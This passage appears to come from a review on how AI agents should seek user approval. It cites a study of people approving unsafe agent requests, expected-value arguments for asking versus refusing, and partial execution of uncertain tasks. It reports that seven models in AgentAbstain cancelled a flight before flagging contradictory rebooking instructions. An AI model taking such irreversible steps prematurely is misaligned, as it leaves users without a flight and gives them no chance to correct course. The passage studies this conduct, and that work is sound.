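*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people approve actions they should reject. Each of 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contains the raw invoices.

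| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Showing the exact arguments helped, but people still approved more than two in five unsafe requests. Stating the consequence reduced this to about one in four. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance, so the evidence supports giving people the relevant facts more strongly than it supports this way of arranging them.

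If a user approved the flight call at the rates in the last row, asking for approval would lose 0.45 on average at a loss of 9, which is worse than refusing. With the short description, asking would lose 1.6. A wrong departure city is probably easier to notice than most of the violations in the study, but a user who approves every right call would still have to catch about six in seven wrong ones before asking for approval was better than refusing. For it to be better than asking about the departure city, the user would have to catch about 98%, assuming the agent drops a rejected call without trying to correct it.

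Another advantage of an open question about one argument, such as "Which city are you leaving from?", is that a user can't answer it by clicking "yes". Pochampally found that agents went ahead after a plain yes in 117 of 120 cases where they had asked only for permission. They went ahead in 75% of cases when the question also asked for information, and in 33% when it was about timing. For a costly booking, an agent could ask for the missing city first and then request approval for the completed call.

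### Executing only the part that is certain

Sometimes the agent can make progress without refusing the request or waiting for an answer. It can search for Friday's flights from Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth while the user decides which city is right. The search changes nothing, and the results remain useful whichever city the user chooses. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computations that divides actions in a similar way. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without approval, but they need approval to change files elsewhere or submit a computation.

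A database agent may even be able to finish the task without asking which interpretation the user meant. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) describes a system that runs queries for the possible interpretations of a question and, if they all give the same answer, returns it. The system also checks possible corrections to the data, because interpretations that agree now could disagree once someone fixes a record. In one test, swapping values in the database made the competing queries give different answers in 424 of 1,206 cases. This approach works because a query that only reads data does no harm if it is the wrong one, so it doesn't extend to actions such as buying a ticket.

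Executing a step first can be unsafe even when the agent is sure of that step. In one task from *AgentAbstain*, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook on the next departure. The instruction to cancel is clear, but cancelling is useful only if the rebooking succeeds. Seven models cancelled the flight before they reported that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

Suppose the change has a value of 1, being left without a flight has a value of −9, and there is an 80% chance that a suitable seat is available. Cancelling first has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while checking for a seat and cancelling only if there is one has an expected value of 0.8. The agent should therefore execute the certain part early only if the user would still be glad of it, or could easily undo it, if the rest fails.

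A single function call is harder to divide, because the tool needs all its required arguments at once. An agent can leave out an optional argument that it doubts. In the Rodin call, dropping `year=1882` would have removed the error. But some optional arguments limit what a call does. If a file-deletion tool has an optional `folder` argument that restricts it to one folder, leaving that argument out could delete everything.

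When the certain steps are safe, the agent can carry them out and pause before the doubtful one. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes in tasks with many steps. Confirming the work at selected points reduced the average completion time by 13.5% compared with checking it only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. Their model places these pauses to save time, weighing the effort of checking against the work wasted if a mistake is found late. An agent that handles bookings or payments also needs to pause before any step it can't reverse, even if this slows the task.
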